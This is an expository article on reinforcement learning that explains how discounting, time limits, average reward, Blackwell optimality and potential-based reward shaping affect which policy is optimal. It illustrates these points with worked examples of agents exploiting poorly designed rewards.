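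Changing the horizon can change which policy is best. In another of Knox's examples, an agent chooses between two loops of two steps each. The first gives rewards of 1 and then 0, and the second gives 0 and then 2. Their values are $1/(1-\gamma^2)$ and $2\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, so the second loop becomes the better choice once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.5. Someone who lowers $\gamma$ to speed up training may therefore also change the agent's task.

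The new task can be much worse than the old one. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) describes a corridor with positions 0 to 5 and the goal at 5. The agent moves one position left or right, and each move from position $x$ costs $x+1$. Moving left at position 0 leaves the agent where it is, at a cost of 1. Walking to the goal from position 0 costs $1+2+3+4+5 = 15$, and never arriving has infinite cost, so without discounting the best policy is to walk to the goal.

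With $\gamma = 0.9$, walking costs about 11.4 and staying at position 0 forever costs $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The best policy is now to stay. This remains true for any $\gamma$ below about 0.916. The cost function is correct and the undiscounted problem has a perfectly good finite solution, so here the discount alone is to blame. Georgiev and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent can reach its goal but can also go round in a cycle, some choice of positive costs and discount factor makes cycling optimal. (For similar reasons, a finite discounted cost does not show that a controlled machine is stable.)

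### Stopping the clock

A fixed time limit also makes every total reward finite without a discount. In the race, circling until time runs out still earns more than finishing at once if the limit is 31 steps or more.

That comparison assumes that the agent either finishes at once or never does. If it can leave at the start of any lap, it does best to circle for as long as it can while still finishing before time runs out. Under a limit of 300 steps, it completes 99 laps, finishes on step 298 and earns 109. The lap bonus already does harm with a limit of four steps, since one lap followed by the finish earns 11. A time limit therefore caps the agent's gain from the designer's mistake but doesn't eliminate it.

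To carry out such a plan, the agent has to know how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the "Last Moment" problem, in which an agent can wait for a reward of 0 or jump into a trap. The jump gives a reward of 1, and every later step in the trap gives −1. The best policy is to jump on the last step. But the state looks the same on every step, so in a long episode, an agent that doesn't know the remaining time does best never to jump. The remaining time has to be part of the state for the problem to be Markov.

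They also trained simulated robots with and without the remaining time as an input, using PPO, a common policy gradient method. With it, a one-legged robot called Hopper learned to throw itself forward at the end of the run, which gained it some distance but would have made it fall if the run had continued. Without it and with $\gamma = 1$, training often became unstable, and one agent stayed in place and collected a bonus for not falling over. Agents that had the same reward and knew the remaining time did much better, so the idling was mostly a failure of learning rather than a result of the bonus.

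Many time limits exist only to make training convenient, and the designer wants behaviour that would still be good without them. The learning algorithm should then treat the cut-off as an interruption, not the end of the task. Pardo and colleagues do this by adding the estimated value of the last state to the rewards collected before the cut-off. With this correction, an agent trained on the Hopper task in runs of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

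### Average reward

For tasks that really do go on forever, the usual alternative to discounting is the average reward per step:

$$g_\pi(s) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{n-1} \mid s_0 = s\,\right]$$

Averaging the reward over time ranks the two server controllers, whose totals were both infinite. The one that never stops averages 1 per second, and the one that pauses for a minute every hour averages 59/60 per second.

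In the race, circling earns an average of 1/3 per step, while finishing earns an average of 0 because the prize of 10 is spread over a number of steps that grows without limit. A prize of a million would also average 0, so no finite prize can make the agent finish. Discounting had removed this problem, and average reward brings it back. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) points out that the average is unaffected by any reward earned in finite time. This makes it unusable for episodic tasks, because every policy that is sure to end averages 0, whether it ends at the goal or in the pit.

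Like the undiscounted return, the average reward can jump when the policy barely changes. An agent that circles forever averages 1/3, but one that leaves with probability 0.001 on each lap averages 0. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that such jumps can make gradient methods inefficient.

One way to use average reward on an episodic task is to send the agent back to the start whenever it reaches the goal. In the race, if each round takes $n$ steps, finishing earns an average of $10/n$ per step. This is more than 1/3 when a round takes fewer than 30 steps, so a finite prize can again make finishing the better choice.

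But the size of the prize now matters in both directions, as Georgiev and colleagues show. Suppose that the cheapest route to a goal costs 10 and takes 10 steps, including the return to the start. A rougher route costs 12 but takes only 6 steps, and a robot can also idle in a corner at a cost of 0.1 per step. With a bonus $B$ for each arrival, the three averages are

$$\frac{B-10}{10}, \qquad \frac{B-12}{6}, \qquad -0.1$$

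If $B$ is below 9, the robot idles. If it is above 15, the robot takes the rougher route, because arriving more often is worth the extra cost. Only a bonus between 9 and 15 gives the policy that is best for a single trip. To choose a bonus in that range, the designer has to know the costs and lengths of the alternatives.

### Bias and Blackwell optimality

Many policies tie on average reward. A server controller that wastes its first ten minutes and then works perfectly has the same average as one that works from the start. The bias, which is the total amount by which a policy's rewards exceed its long-run average, separates them. It is 0 for the second controller and −600 for the first. (If this total keeps oscillating, as in the race, the bias is its mean over a cycle.) Bowling and colleagues prove that a policy with a higher average eventually has a higher running total and stays ahead.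 The same is true of a policy with an equal average and a higher bias.

Discounted value contains both numbers. When $\gamma$ is close to 1,

$$V_\pi(s) \approx \frac{g_\pi(s)}{1-\gamma} + h_\pi(s)$$

where $h_\pi$ is the bias. For circling, the average and the bias are both 1/3, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the formula gives $33.33 + 0.33 = 33.67$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the term with the average grows without limit, and any difference in average reward eventually outweighs everything else. If two policies are sure to end, both averages are 0 and the comparison comes down to the bias, which is then simply the undiscounted return.

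A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every $\gamma$ close enough to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has such a policy, and Grand-Clément and Petrik give a short version of the argument. For a fixed policy, the discounted values solve a system of linear equations, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many points. It is enough to compare policies that fix one action per state. There are finitely many of these, so beyond some $\gamma$ below 1, no two of them change order. A policy that is optimal beyond that point stays optimal as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

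A long enough horizon therefore settles which policy is best, but it may not be the policy the designer wanted. In the original race, the ranking of policies last changes at a discount factor of 0.9655, and the Blackwell-optimal policy is to circle. A Blackwell-optimal policy also has the best average reward and the best bias, so it meets about the strictest standard for a given reward function, but this doesn't help when the reward function is wrong.

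As *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes, the proof also shows that the discount factors from 0 to 1 divide into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. The race with the finish seven steps away has three segments. As $\gamma$ rises, the optimal policy changes from circling to finishing and back to circling. Seeing the same behaviour at a few values of $\gamma$ therefore doesn't guarantee it at the values in between.

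The discount factor $\gamma$ may have to be very close to 1. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) report that in problems with chance events and $n$ states, $1/(1-\gamma)$ may have to be on the order of $2^{n/3}$. For 60 states that is about a million, or $\gamma \approx 0.999999$. If nothing is random and the designer only wants the best average reward, $1/(1-\gamma)$ can be much smaller. An older result that they cite shows that $8Wn^3$ is sufficient when the rewards are whole numbers no larger than $W$. For the race, with four states and $W = 10$, this comes to 5,120, although 29 is enough.

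Many problems need nothing as extreme as these worst cases. But the time needed to compute a discounted optimum also tends to grow with $1/(1-\gamma)$, and an agent still learning about its environment can't calculate the threshold.

### Does γ belong to the problem or the algorithm?

Knox distinguishes two discount factors that often share one symbol. One is part of the problem definition and determines which policies count as good. The other is a setting of the learning algorithm, and it may be lower to make learning more stable. In the deep reinforcement learning papers he has seen, the algorithm's discount factor is at most 0.999 and usually no higher than 0.99.

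He recommends leaving the discount out of the problem definition for every episodic task. He argues that people don't judge outcomes by exponential discounting, so a discount makes the objective less like what they want. It also makes returns harder to interpret. With a reward of −1 per step and no discount, the expected return is minus the average time to the goal, which can be measured directly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is a number between 0 and −100 with no such simple meaning. This advice assumes that the best policy ends the episode, which is false in the race, an episodic task whose best undiscounted return is infinite.

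Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) go further in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* and object to any discounting in continuing tasks. Under the standard definition, a policy is optimal if it has the highest discounted value in every state. Such a policy always exists when the agent can choose its action separately for each state. But large problems require function approximation, which uses a formula with adjustable weights that can't represent every policy. Suppose a controller can't tell the kitchen from the cellar and has to use the same setting in both. One setting is worth 10 starting from the kitchen and 4 from the cellar, and the other is worth 6 and 9. Each setting is better in one room, so the definition gives no way to choose between them.

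Averaging the discounted return over the starting states gives a single number, $J(\pi)$, for each policy. Naik and colleagues object that a continuing task may never return to its starting states, so those states should not get special weight. The objection has some merit, because with one step per second and $\gamma = 0.99$, 99% of the weight falls on the first eight minutes, which is an odd way to judge a machine that will run for years.

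They then consider weighting each state by $d_\pi(s)$, the share of time that the agent spends there in the long run. If the agent starts in a state drawn with these probabilities, its expected reward is the same at every later step, namely the average reward $\bar g_\pi$. Its discounted value is therefore

$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,V_\pi(s) = \bar g_\pi\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \frac{\bar g_\pi}{1-\gamma}$$

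If states are weighted by how often the agent visits them, the discount factor multiplies every policy's score by the same constant and doesn't change the ranking. Maximising the discounted score is therefore equivalent to maximising average reward, whatever the value of $\gamma$. Naik and colleagues conclude that researchers should maximise average reward explicitly.

Their title is stronger than their argument, because maximising $J(\pi)$ from the starting states is a well-defined optimisation problem, even if it is often the wrong one for a continuing task. There is also a practical reason to discount, since a continuing task needs some way to keep its values finite. Knox, who accepts the argument about function approximation, still calls discounting a "seemingly necessary evil" for such tasks. Average reward also keeps values finite, but it leaves out everything that happens in finite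 time, including a disastrous first year. According to Grand-Clément and Petrik, nearly all recent algorithms for average reward rely on strong assumptions about the environment. A common one is that under every policy the agent ends up circulating among a single set of states. Checking this is NP-hard even with a full model.

Much of the disagreement goes away if one asks what a particular $\gamma$ stands for. Boutilier and colleagues give two good reasons to include $\gamma$ in the problem: an early reward may be worth more because the owner can invest it, and a robot may break down. A $\gamma$ of 0.99 is part of the problem if the robot has a 1% chance of breaking down at each step, but it is a setting of the algorithm if an engineer picked it because training failed at 0.999. In the second case, the engineer should judge the trained policy by some other measure. That measure also has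 to be chosen carefully, because an agent trained on the race with $\gamma = 0.95$ finishes, as the designer wanted, but scores only 10 on the undiscounted proxy reward.

### Which goals a reward can express

There is also a case that $\gamma$ belongs to the goal itself, and it comes from the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton, one of Naik's co-authors, put forward in 2004. Of the five axioms of Bowling and colleagues, the four from expected utility theory require a person to be able to compare any two options, to have no circular preferences, to keep the same preference when both options are mixed with a third, and to have a break-even point between a better and a worse option. Preferences that also meet the fifth axiom have a utility $u$ of the form

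$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t$ is a single step and $h$ is the history that follows it.

The fifth axiom determines $\gamma(t)$. If a fair coin decides between a good future and a bad one, and a person has to insert an extra step $t$ before one of them, she doesn't mind which she delays when $\gamma(t) = 1$, but would rather delay the bad one when $\gamma(t)$ is below 1. We can calculate $\gamma(t)$ from the utility of repeating a step. If taking it once has a utility of 1 and taking it twice in a row has a utility of 1.9, then $\gamma(t) = 0.9$. A designer with settled preferences therefore can't choose the problem's discount factor freely, although the algorithm may still use a different one. $\gamma(t)$ can also vary between steps, so the usual single constant is a special case.

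The goal of making money within a limit on expected harm violates the axioms. In a small example, the limit is an expected safety score of at least zero. A risky plan earns 1 and scores −1, and a safe plan earns 0 and scores +1. Tossing a coin between them earns 0.5 and scores 0 on average, so the coin toss is allowed and is preferred to the risky plan, which is not allowed. Mixing each of these two options half and half with the safe plan reverses the preference. The coin toss mixture earns 0.25 and scores 0.5, while the risky mixture earns 0.5 and scores 0. Both are allowed, so the risky mixture is now preferred because it earns more, and no single reward can reproduce this reversal.

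Other failures are easier to repair. A patrol robot might have to turn left at one of two junctions and right at the other, in either order. Whether it should turn left at the second junction depends on which way it turned at the first, so a reward that depends only on the current step can't express the task. Adding a record of the first turn to the state fixes this.

The theorem doesn't require finite returns. Its axioms concern finite histories, and $\gamma(t)$ may equal 1 everywhere even if the sum of rewards then grows without limit. The axioms also don't rule out a mistaken reward, because all five hold for the preferences generated by any reward function of this form, including the lap bonus.

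### Closing the gap between discounted and total returns

Many designers want a high total but train with a discount. Recent work asks when the two objectives agree. The clearest positive result concerns tasks that end within a fixed number of steps and pay 1 for success at the end and nothing otherwise. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, show that for $\gamma$ close to 1

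$$J_\gamma(\pi) \approx p(\pi)\,\bigl[\,1-(1-\gamma)(L(\pi)-1)\,\bigr]$$

where $p(\pi)$ is the probability of success and $L(\pi)$ is the average length of a successful run. The probability of success dominates, and the discount only breaks ties in favour of shorter runs. They prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy in this setting has the highest possible success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful runs.

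A discount that is too strong favors faster policies over more reliable ones. In a version of their example, one policy always succeeds, taking three steps in 80% of runs and four in the rest. Another takes two steps and succeeds 90% of the time. Their discounted values are $0.8\gamma^2 + 0.2\gamma^3$ and $0.9\gamma$, so the less reliable policy has the higher value if $\gamma$ is below about 0.915. When Ayoub and colleagues applied a mild discount to language models solving mathematics problems, the answers became substantially shorter and stayed as accurate.

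Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, are more pessimistic about tasks with cycles. In their example, an agent gets a reward of −1 for moving from one state to another. There it can end the run for a reward of −1 or go back for a reward of $\gamma$. From the first state, cycling forever has a discounted value of −1 and ending the run has a value of $-1-\gamma$, so cycling is better for every $\gamma$ below 1. Yet without discounting, each round trip loses $1-\gamma$, so the total falls without limit.

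They take this to show that raising $\gamma$ may never close the gap. But the reward in the example contains $\gamma$, so the task changes whenever $\gamma$ does. If the reward for going back is fixed at 0.99, ending the run becomes the better choice once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.9967, in line with Blackwell's theorem. The example does show that no single value of $\gamma$ is high enough for every task.

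Their first remedy is to change the value that the algorithm assigns to the end of a run, which is normally 0. In a deterministic task with the same reward $c$ at every step, never ending has a discounted value of $c/(1-\gamma)$. If $c$ is negative and the end value is above $c/(1-\gamma)$, discounted and total returns rank policies identically. With a reward of −1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, any end value above −100 satisfies this condition, including the usual 0. Discounting therefore doesn't change the ranking of policies in an ordinary maze with the same negative reward at every step. This result doesn't cover the corridor of Georgiev and colleagues, where the rewards vary from place to place.

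For more complicated tasks, Yin and colleagues adjust the recorded rewards so that past runs with higher total returns also have higher discounted returns. Their algorithm sorts the runs by total return and spreads the changes over the rewards within each run. They report that this makes training less sensitive to the choice of $\gamma$ and improves results on tasks with long runs.

All of this helps only if the total return measures what the designer wants. When every reward is positive, the policy with the highest total never ends the run, so Yin and colleagues lower the end value until the agent avoids ending it. In the race at $\gamma = 0.95$, the agent finishes, but making the discounted ranking match the ranking by total return would make it circle instead.

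## Reward shaping: which extra rewards keep the best policy

A designer who wants an agent to reach a goal can reward it only on arrival. Such a reward is often correct but hard to learn from, because an agent that starts out acting at random may never arrive. Bahrpeyma (2026) gives the example, in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, of a robot that has to reach for an object, grasp it and put it in place before it receives any reward. Designers therefore add rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. The agent trains on the original, or base, reward plus the extra reward, but the designer still judges it by the base reward alone.

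A designer might add a reward like the race's lap bonus for this purpose, but that bonus completely changed the best policy. A theorem from 1999 identifies a large class of extra rewards that always leave the best policy unchanged.

### A bicycle that went round in circles

The theorem was partly a response to an experiment with a simulated bicycle. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998) describes how an agent penalised for falling over learned to balance the bicycle after about 500 falls on average. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, also wanted the agent to ride to a particular place. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to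 a passage from their paper quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016).

Circling earned reward because the bicycle gained points for moving towards the goal but lost none for moving away. Suppose, for illustration, that the reward was 1 point per metre gained. A circle with a radius of 30 metres takes the bicycle 60 metres nearer to any goal outside the circle and then 60 metres further away, so each round earns 60 points. Riding straight to a goal 600 metres away earns 600 points. The circling bicycle earns as much in ten rounds, and can keep earning 60 points a round for as long as it stays upright.

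### A loop of four cells

The same fault appears in a much smaller problem. Four cells, A, B, C and D, form a one-way loop. From C the agent can also step to the goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. The goal is 3 steps from A, 2 from B, 1 from C and 4 from D. The designer adds 1 point for every step toward the goal and subtracts nothing for the step from C to D, which takes the agent further away.

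Without discounting, an agent that starts in A and leaves at the first opportunity gets 10 for the goal and 3 for progress. Every extra round adds another 3 points, so circling has an infinite return. A cost per step would stop this only if it were above 0.75, because a round has four steps. (In a similar example of Klassen's, each step costs 1, but the bonus is 3 and circling pays again.)

The remedy is to penalize the agent for moving away from the goal. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and gives the agent the change in potential as an extra reward on each move. Here the potential can be minus the distance to the goal.

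| Move | Distance to goal | Progress bonus | Change in potential | With γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 to 2 | +1 | +1 | +1.2 |
| B to C | 2 to 1 | +1 | +1 | +1.1 |
| C to D | 1 to 4 | 0 | −3 | −2.6 |
| D to A | 4 to 3 | +1 | +1 | +1.3 |
| Whole round | | +3 | 0 | +1.03 (discounted) |

The agent now loses exactly as many points going from C to D as it gained on the other three moves, so it gets 13 points for reaching the goal from A no matter how many times it goes around the loop first.

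### The theorem and its proof

With discounting, the extra reward needs a factor of $\gamma$:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a potential-based shaping term leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The potential can be any function of the state, even a very bad guess about where the goal is. For $\gamma$ below 1, it must be bounded, which is automatic with finitely many states, and stay fixed during training. For $\gamma = 1$, Klassen lists two more conditions: there is a state that the agent can never leave and that gives no further reward, and every policy is proper, meaning that it reaches this state with probability 1.

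The shortest proof adds up the extra rewards along a run. After $n$ steps their discounted sum is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

When the agent enters a state at time $t$, it gains $\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$, and when it moves on, it loses the same amount. Everything cancels except the potentials of the last state and the first. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded, the term for the last state shrinks to zero as the run continues. Averaging over all runs then gives, for every policy $\pi$,

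$$V'_\pi(s) = V_\pi(s) - \Phi(s)$$

where $V'_\pi$ is the value with the extra reward. The shift depends on where the agent starts but not on its policy. From any given state, all policies therefore keep their order and the distances between them, so a policy that was nearly optimal still is.

The original proof starts from Bellman's equation instead. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the equation for the base reward gives the equation for the shaped reward, with $Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$ in place of $Q^*(s,a)$. This lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action doesn't change.

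The last column of the table is consistent with the proof, even though a round that starts in A now brings in 1.03 points of extra reward. Circling forever brings in 3 extra points in total, and leaving at C also brings in $1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 3$. Both totals equal $-\Phi(A)$, as required.

Shaping with a bounded potential $\Phi$ doesn't change any policy's average reward. With $\gamma = 1$, the extra rewards over $n$ steps add up to $\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$. Because $\Phi$ is bounded, this difference divided by $n$ goes to zero as $n$ grows.

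### Why no other form is always safe

Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any extra reward that can't be written as a potential difference changes the best policy in at least one MDP.

The idea is easiest to see with $\gamma = 1$. Take a terminal state $g$ and set $\Phi(s) = -F(s,g)$, where $F(s,g)$ is the extra reward for moving from $s$ straight to $g$. If $F$ is not the potential difference for this $\Phi$, there are two states $s$ and $s'$ with

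$$F(s,s') + F(s',g) \neq F(s,g)$$

Going from $s$ to $g$ through $s'$ therefore earns a different amount of extra reward than going there directly. Let $\delta > 0$ be the size of the difference. Suppose these are the only two routes in an MDP, and the route with less extra reward earns $\delta/2$ more base reward. That route is best under the base reward, but the other is better by $\delta/2$ once the extra reward is added. The same construction works if two actions lead to the same state with different extra rewards.

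This result concerns what can happen in some MDP, so other extra rewards can still be harmless in a particular one. In the loop of four cells, for example, the plain progress bonus is harmless at $\gamma = 0.9$, because an agent in C gets 11 for leaving, including the bonus, and about 7.1 for circling forever. The bonus changes the best policy once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.934. A designer has to know the whole task to rely on such a bonus being harmless, whereas potential-based shaping is safe without that knowledge.

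### When a run ends

If a run ends in state $s_N$ after $N$ steps, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ does not shrink to zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that this term can change the best policy. In the paper's example, an agent chooses between two terminal states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. Starting from a state with potential 0, the agent gets $100 + 10\gamma$ for the first and $1000\gamma$ for the second, so it chooses the second whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

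His solution is to set the potential to zero wherever a run ends. Dropping the extra reward on the final move isn't enough, because that leaves over the potential of the second-to-last state. Without discounting, all terminal states could share any potential, since every run that ends would gain the same amount, but with discounting the potential has to be zero. For example, if every terminal state had a potential of 5 and $\gamma$ were 0.9, ending the run after one step would add 4.5 points and ending it after 20 steps only about 0.6, which would give the agent an unintended incentive to finish quickly.

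The terminal condition also explains why adding a constant to every reward is harmless in a continuing task but not when runs can end. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding $c$ to every reward is the same as shaping with a constant potential of $c/(\gamma-1)$. This potential is valid until a run ends, when it violates the terminal condition.

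The potential of the last state also matters when a training run stops at a time limit. Grześ sets it to zero, even if the same state keeps its usual potential in the middle of other runs. This is right if the algorithm treats the cut-off as the end of the task. If the algorithm instead adds the estimated value of the last state, as Pardo and colleagues recommend, that state should keep its usual potential, because its shaped estimate is already lower by $\Phi(s_N)$, which cancels the leftover term.

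### Undiscounted runs that never end

With $\gamma = 1$, a run that never ends causes a different problem. Suppose an agent is next to a goal worth 10 and can either enter it or wait for a reward of 0. The designer gives the waiting cell a potential of 20 and the goal, correctly, a potential of 0. Entering now returns $10 - 20 = -10$. Waiting doesn't change the potential, so it still returns 0, and the best policy is to wait forever. All returns are finite and the shaping is potential-based, but the theorem fails because waiting forever is not a proper policy. The agent never reaches the goal, so the 20 is never subtracted from its return.

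The condition that every policy is proper rules this out, but few real tasks satisfy it. Grześ makes a weaker assumption, that the agent can reach the goal from every state and gets a negative reward on every step until it does. Waiting forever then has a return of minus infinity, with or without shaping by a bounded potential, so it can't become the best policy.

Shaping also cannot make an infinite return finite. In the undiscounted race, circling has an infinite return, and subtracting any finite potential leaves it infinite. Shaping can help with learning only once the returns are known to be finite, so the finiteness test has to come first.

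### Leaving out the discount factor

The waiting cell also shows why the factor $\gamma$ matters. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the correct formula, each step of waiting gives an extra reward of $0.99 \times 20 - 20 = -0.2$. Waiting forever returns −20 and entering still returns −10, so entering is better by 10, as it was without shaping.

Now suppose the designer pays the plain difference $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, which seems the more natural formula. Waiting is free again, entering still returns −10, and the agent waits forever. The plain difference can be split into two parts:

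$$\Phi(s')-\Phi(s) = \bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\bigr] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

The first part doesn't change the best policy. The second is a bonus at every step for being in states with a high potential, here 0.2 per step. Raising $\gamma$ doesn't solve the problem, because the bonus shrinks but later bonuses are discounted less. An agent that stays in one state forever collects a discounted total of $\Phi(s')$ from this bonus at any $\gamma$ below 1. If potentials are negative, the bonus becomes a penalty, which makes a quick exit, such as through the pit, more attractive.

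If the algorithm's discount factor differs from the one in the problem definition, the shaping term must use the algorithm's $\gamma$. *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes a potential for training language models, assumes that the shaping term and the algorithm use the same $\gamma$.

Rewards that language models write for other agents often lack the safe form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its generated rewards omit the discount correction and may contain penalties for standing still, so the theorem doesn't cover them. A one-time milestone bonus is less dangerous than one the agent can collect repeatedly, but it can still change which run is best.

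### Shaping as a head start

Potential-based shaping helps an agent learn without changing the best policy because it acts like a change to the agent's initial value estimates. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two agents that use tabular Q-learning. One receives the shaping reward on top of the base reward. The other receives only the base reward, but its initial estimate for each state-action pair is higher by $\Phi(s)$. Given the same experience, both change their estimates by the same amounts throughout training.

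A single update shows how the proof works. In the loop at $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose the shaped agent starts with estimates of 0. On its first move from A to B it receives 1.2, so its prediction error is 1.2. The other agent starts with estimates of −3 in A and −2 in B and receives no reward. Its error is also $0 + 0.9 \times (-2) - (-3) = 1.2$. Later updates agree for the same reason. Since the two agents' estimates differ by the same amount for every action in a state, the agents also choose actions with the same probabilities under almost all the usual action-selection rules.

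Wiewiora concludes that someone whose agent stores its estimates in a table could add the potential to the initial estimates and leave the reward unchanged. He also warns that if the initial estimates are too low, an agent may take exponentially long to find a goal, even in a deterministic task.

Müller and Kudenko tested how much an agent's initial value estimates matter. They used the true optimal values as the potential, which should be the best possible guidance because every optimal action then has a shaped reward of exactly 0 and every other action has a negative one. On a 25-by-25 grid, agents whose estimates started at 0 quickly found good routes. Agents that started at −1 or +1 had not settled on one after 100,000 steps, even though in theory all the agents had the same best policy. Müller and Kudenko correct such mismatches by shifting the potential of all non-terminal states by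 a constant, chosen to fit the initial estimates and the usual reward per step. This helped in several tasks. But in a grid with a reward of −1 per step, the shift made ending a run anywhere look attractive, and some agents got stuck returning to the place where a time limit had stopped them before.

They also show that the shaping reward for a small step forward can be negative. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a potential of 50, a move that raises the potential by 0.5 earns $0.99 \times 50.5 - 50 = -0.005$. This doesn't change the best policy, but the agent may avoid the move early in training. The constant shift doesn't fix this, so they also make the potential grow exponentially with progress. With the right constant, the sign then depends only on the size of the step, not on the current potential, although very small steps can still get the wrong sign.

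### All rewards with the same best policies

Potential-based shaping is the only kind of extra reward that is safe in every MDP. For a single known MDP, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe every change to the reward that leaves the set of optimal policies as it was. A new reward $R_2$ has the same optimal policies as $R_1$ if and only if there is a function $\Psi$ of the state such that

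$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\bigr] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when $a$ is an optimal action under $R_1$. The average is over the possible next states $s'$. Under the new reward, $\Psi$ is the optimal value function, and the condition requires the old best actions to attain it and all others to fall short.

In the loop at $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, a designer could choose $\Psi = 0$ everywhere. Any reward that is negative for the move from C to D and 0 for every other move then has the right best policy. The prize of 10 is gone, and the penalty can be any size. Potential-based shaping restricts the choice of rewards much more. Using the optimal values as the potential also reduces the prize to 0, but the penalty for moving from C to D must be $0.9 \times 7.29 - 10$, or about −3.44.

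To use this extra freedom, a designer must already know the best actions, which leaves the agent little to learn. The condition also protects only the optimal policies. The ranking of two imperfect policies may reverse, which matters because trained agents are usually imperfect. Skalse and colleagues show that far fewer changes preserve every preference between lotteries over runs. The designer may multiply the reward by a positive number, change it for moves that can never occur, and add potential-based shaping with the same potential in all starting states. These potentials have to match because shaping shifts a run's return by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which would otherwise differ between starting states.

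### Potentials that change during training

Many recent methods learn the potential while the agent trains. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) does this with a model that interprets images and text, and relies on Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 result that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes. *Length Value Model* recommends a fixed potential because the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy.

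Shaping can keep the best policy even when the potential changes during learning, provided that each state's potential is the one in force when the agent arrived there. Devlin and Kudenko's extra reward, $\gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s)$, meets this condition. The agent loses on leaving a state the same amount it gained on arriving, so the telescoping sum still cancels. If a program computes both potentials with the latest version at each step, the amounts no longer match. Bahrpeyma finds that theory offers only limited guidance on how changing rewards interact with neural networks and with the stored experience from which many algorithms learn.

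Dynamic potential-based advice was supposed to turn any advice, such as "+1 for moving right or down", into a potential that leaves the best policy unchanged. It learns a potential for each state and action so that the resulting shaping reward comes to equal the advice. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can change the best policy. If the potential depends on the action, shaping subtracts different amounts from the values of different actions in the same state, and the agent has to add the potential back before it compares them. The method omitted this step on the grounds that its potential started at zero. But once the potential has been learned, the agent is in effect receiving the advice as an ordinary bonus, much like the bonus in the bicycle example.

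Behboudian and colleagues corrected the method and found that good advice then no longer sped up learning. Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged and instead biases the agent's choices towards the advice early in training. The bias gradually falls to zero, so bad advice can slow learning but has no influence in the end.

### Shaping in practice

According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, robotics has mostly kept to ordinary shaping rewards, and most studies of potentials have used grid worlds and other small systems. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) therefore overstate the 1999 paper's influence when they say that after it "everybody changed how they do shaping".

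Language models have made potential-based shaping more attractive because they can provide rough estimates of progress that are too unreliable to use directly as rewards. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) uses such an estimate as the potential. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) similarly bases the potential on a language model's feedback, and contrasts this with systems like Eureka, in which a language model writes the reward function itself and a mistake can change the best policy. Errors in a potential may slow learning, but they don't change the best policy.

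This protection depends on the terminal condition, which is easy to violate when the final result is being judged. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a score for the quality of a language model's reasoning as the potential. The score of the question is zero, so the extra rewards over a whole response add up to the score of the finished response, which is the term Grześ requires to be zero. Of two correct answers, the one with the better score now earns more. Whether a wrong answer could earn more than a correct one depends on how the score is combined with the reward for correctness, and can't be determined from the 1999 theorem.

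### A wrong reward stays wrong

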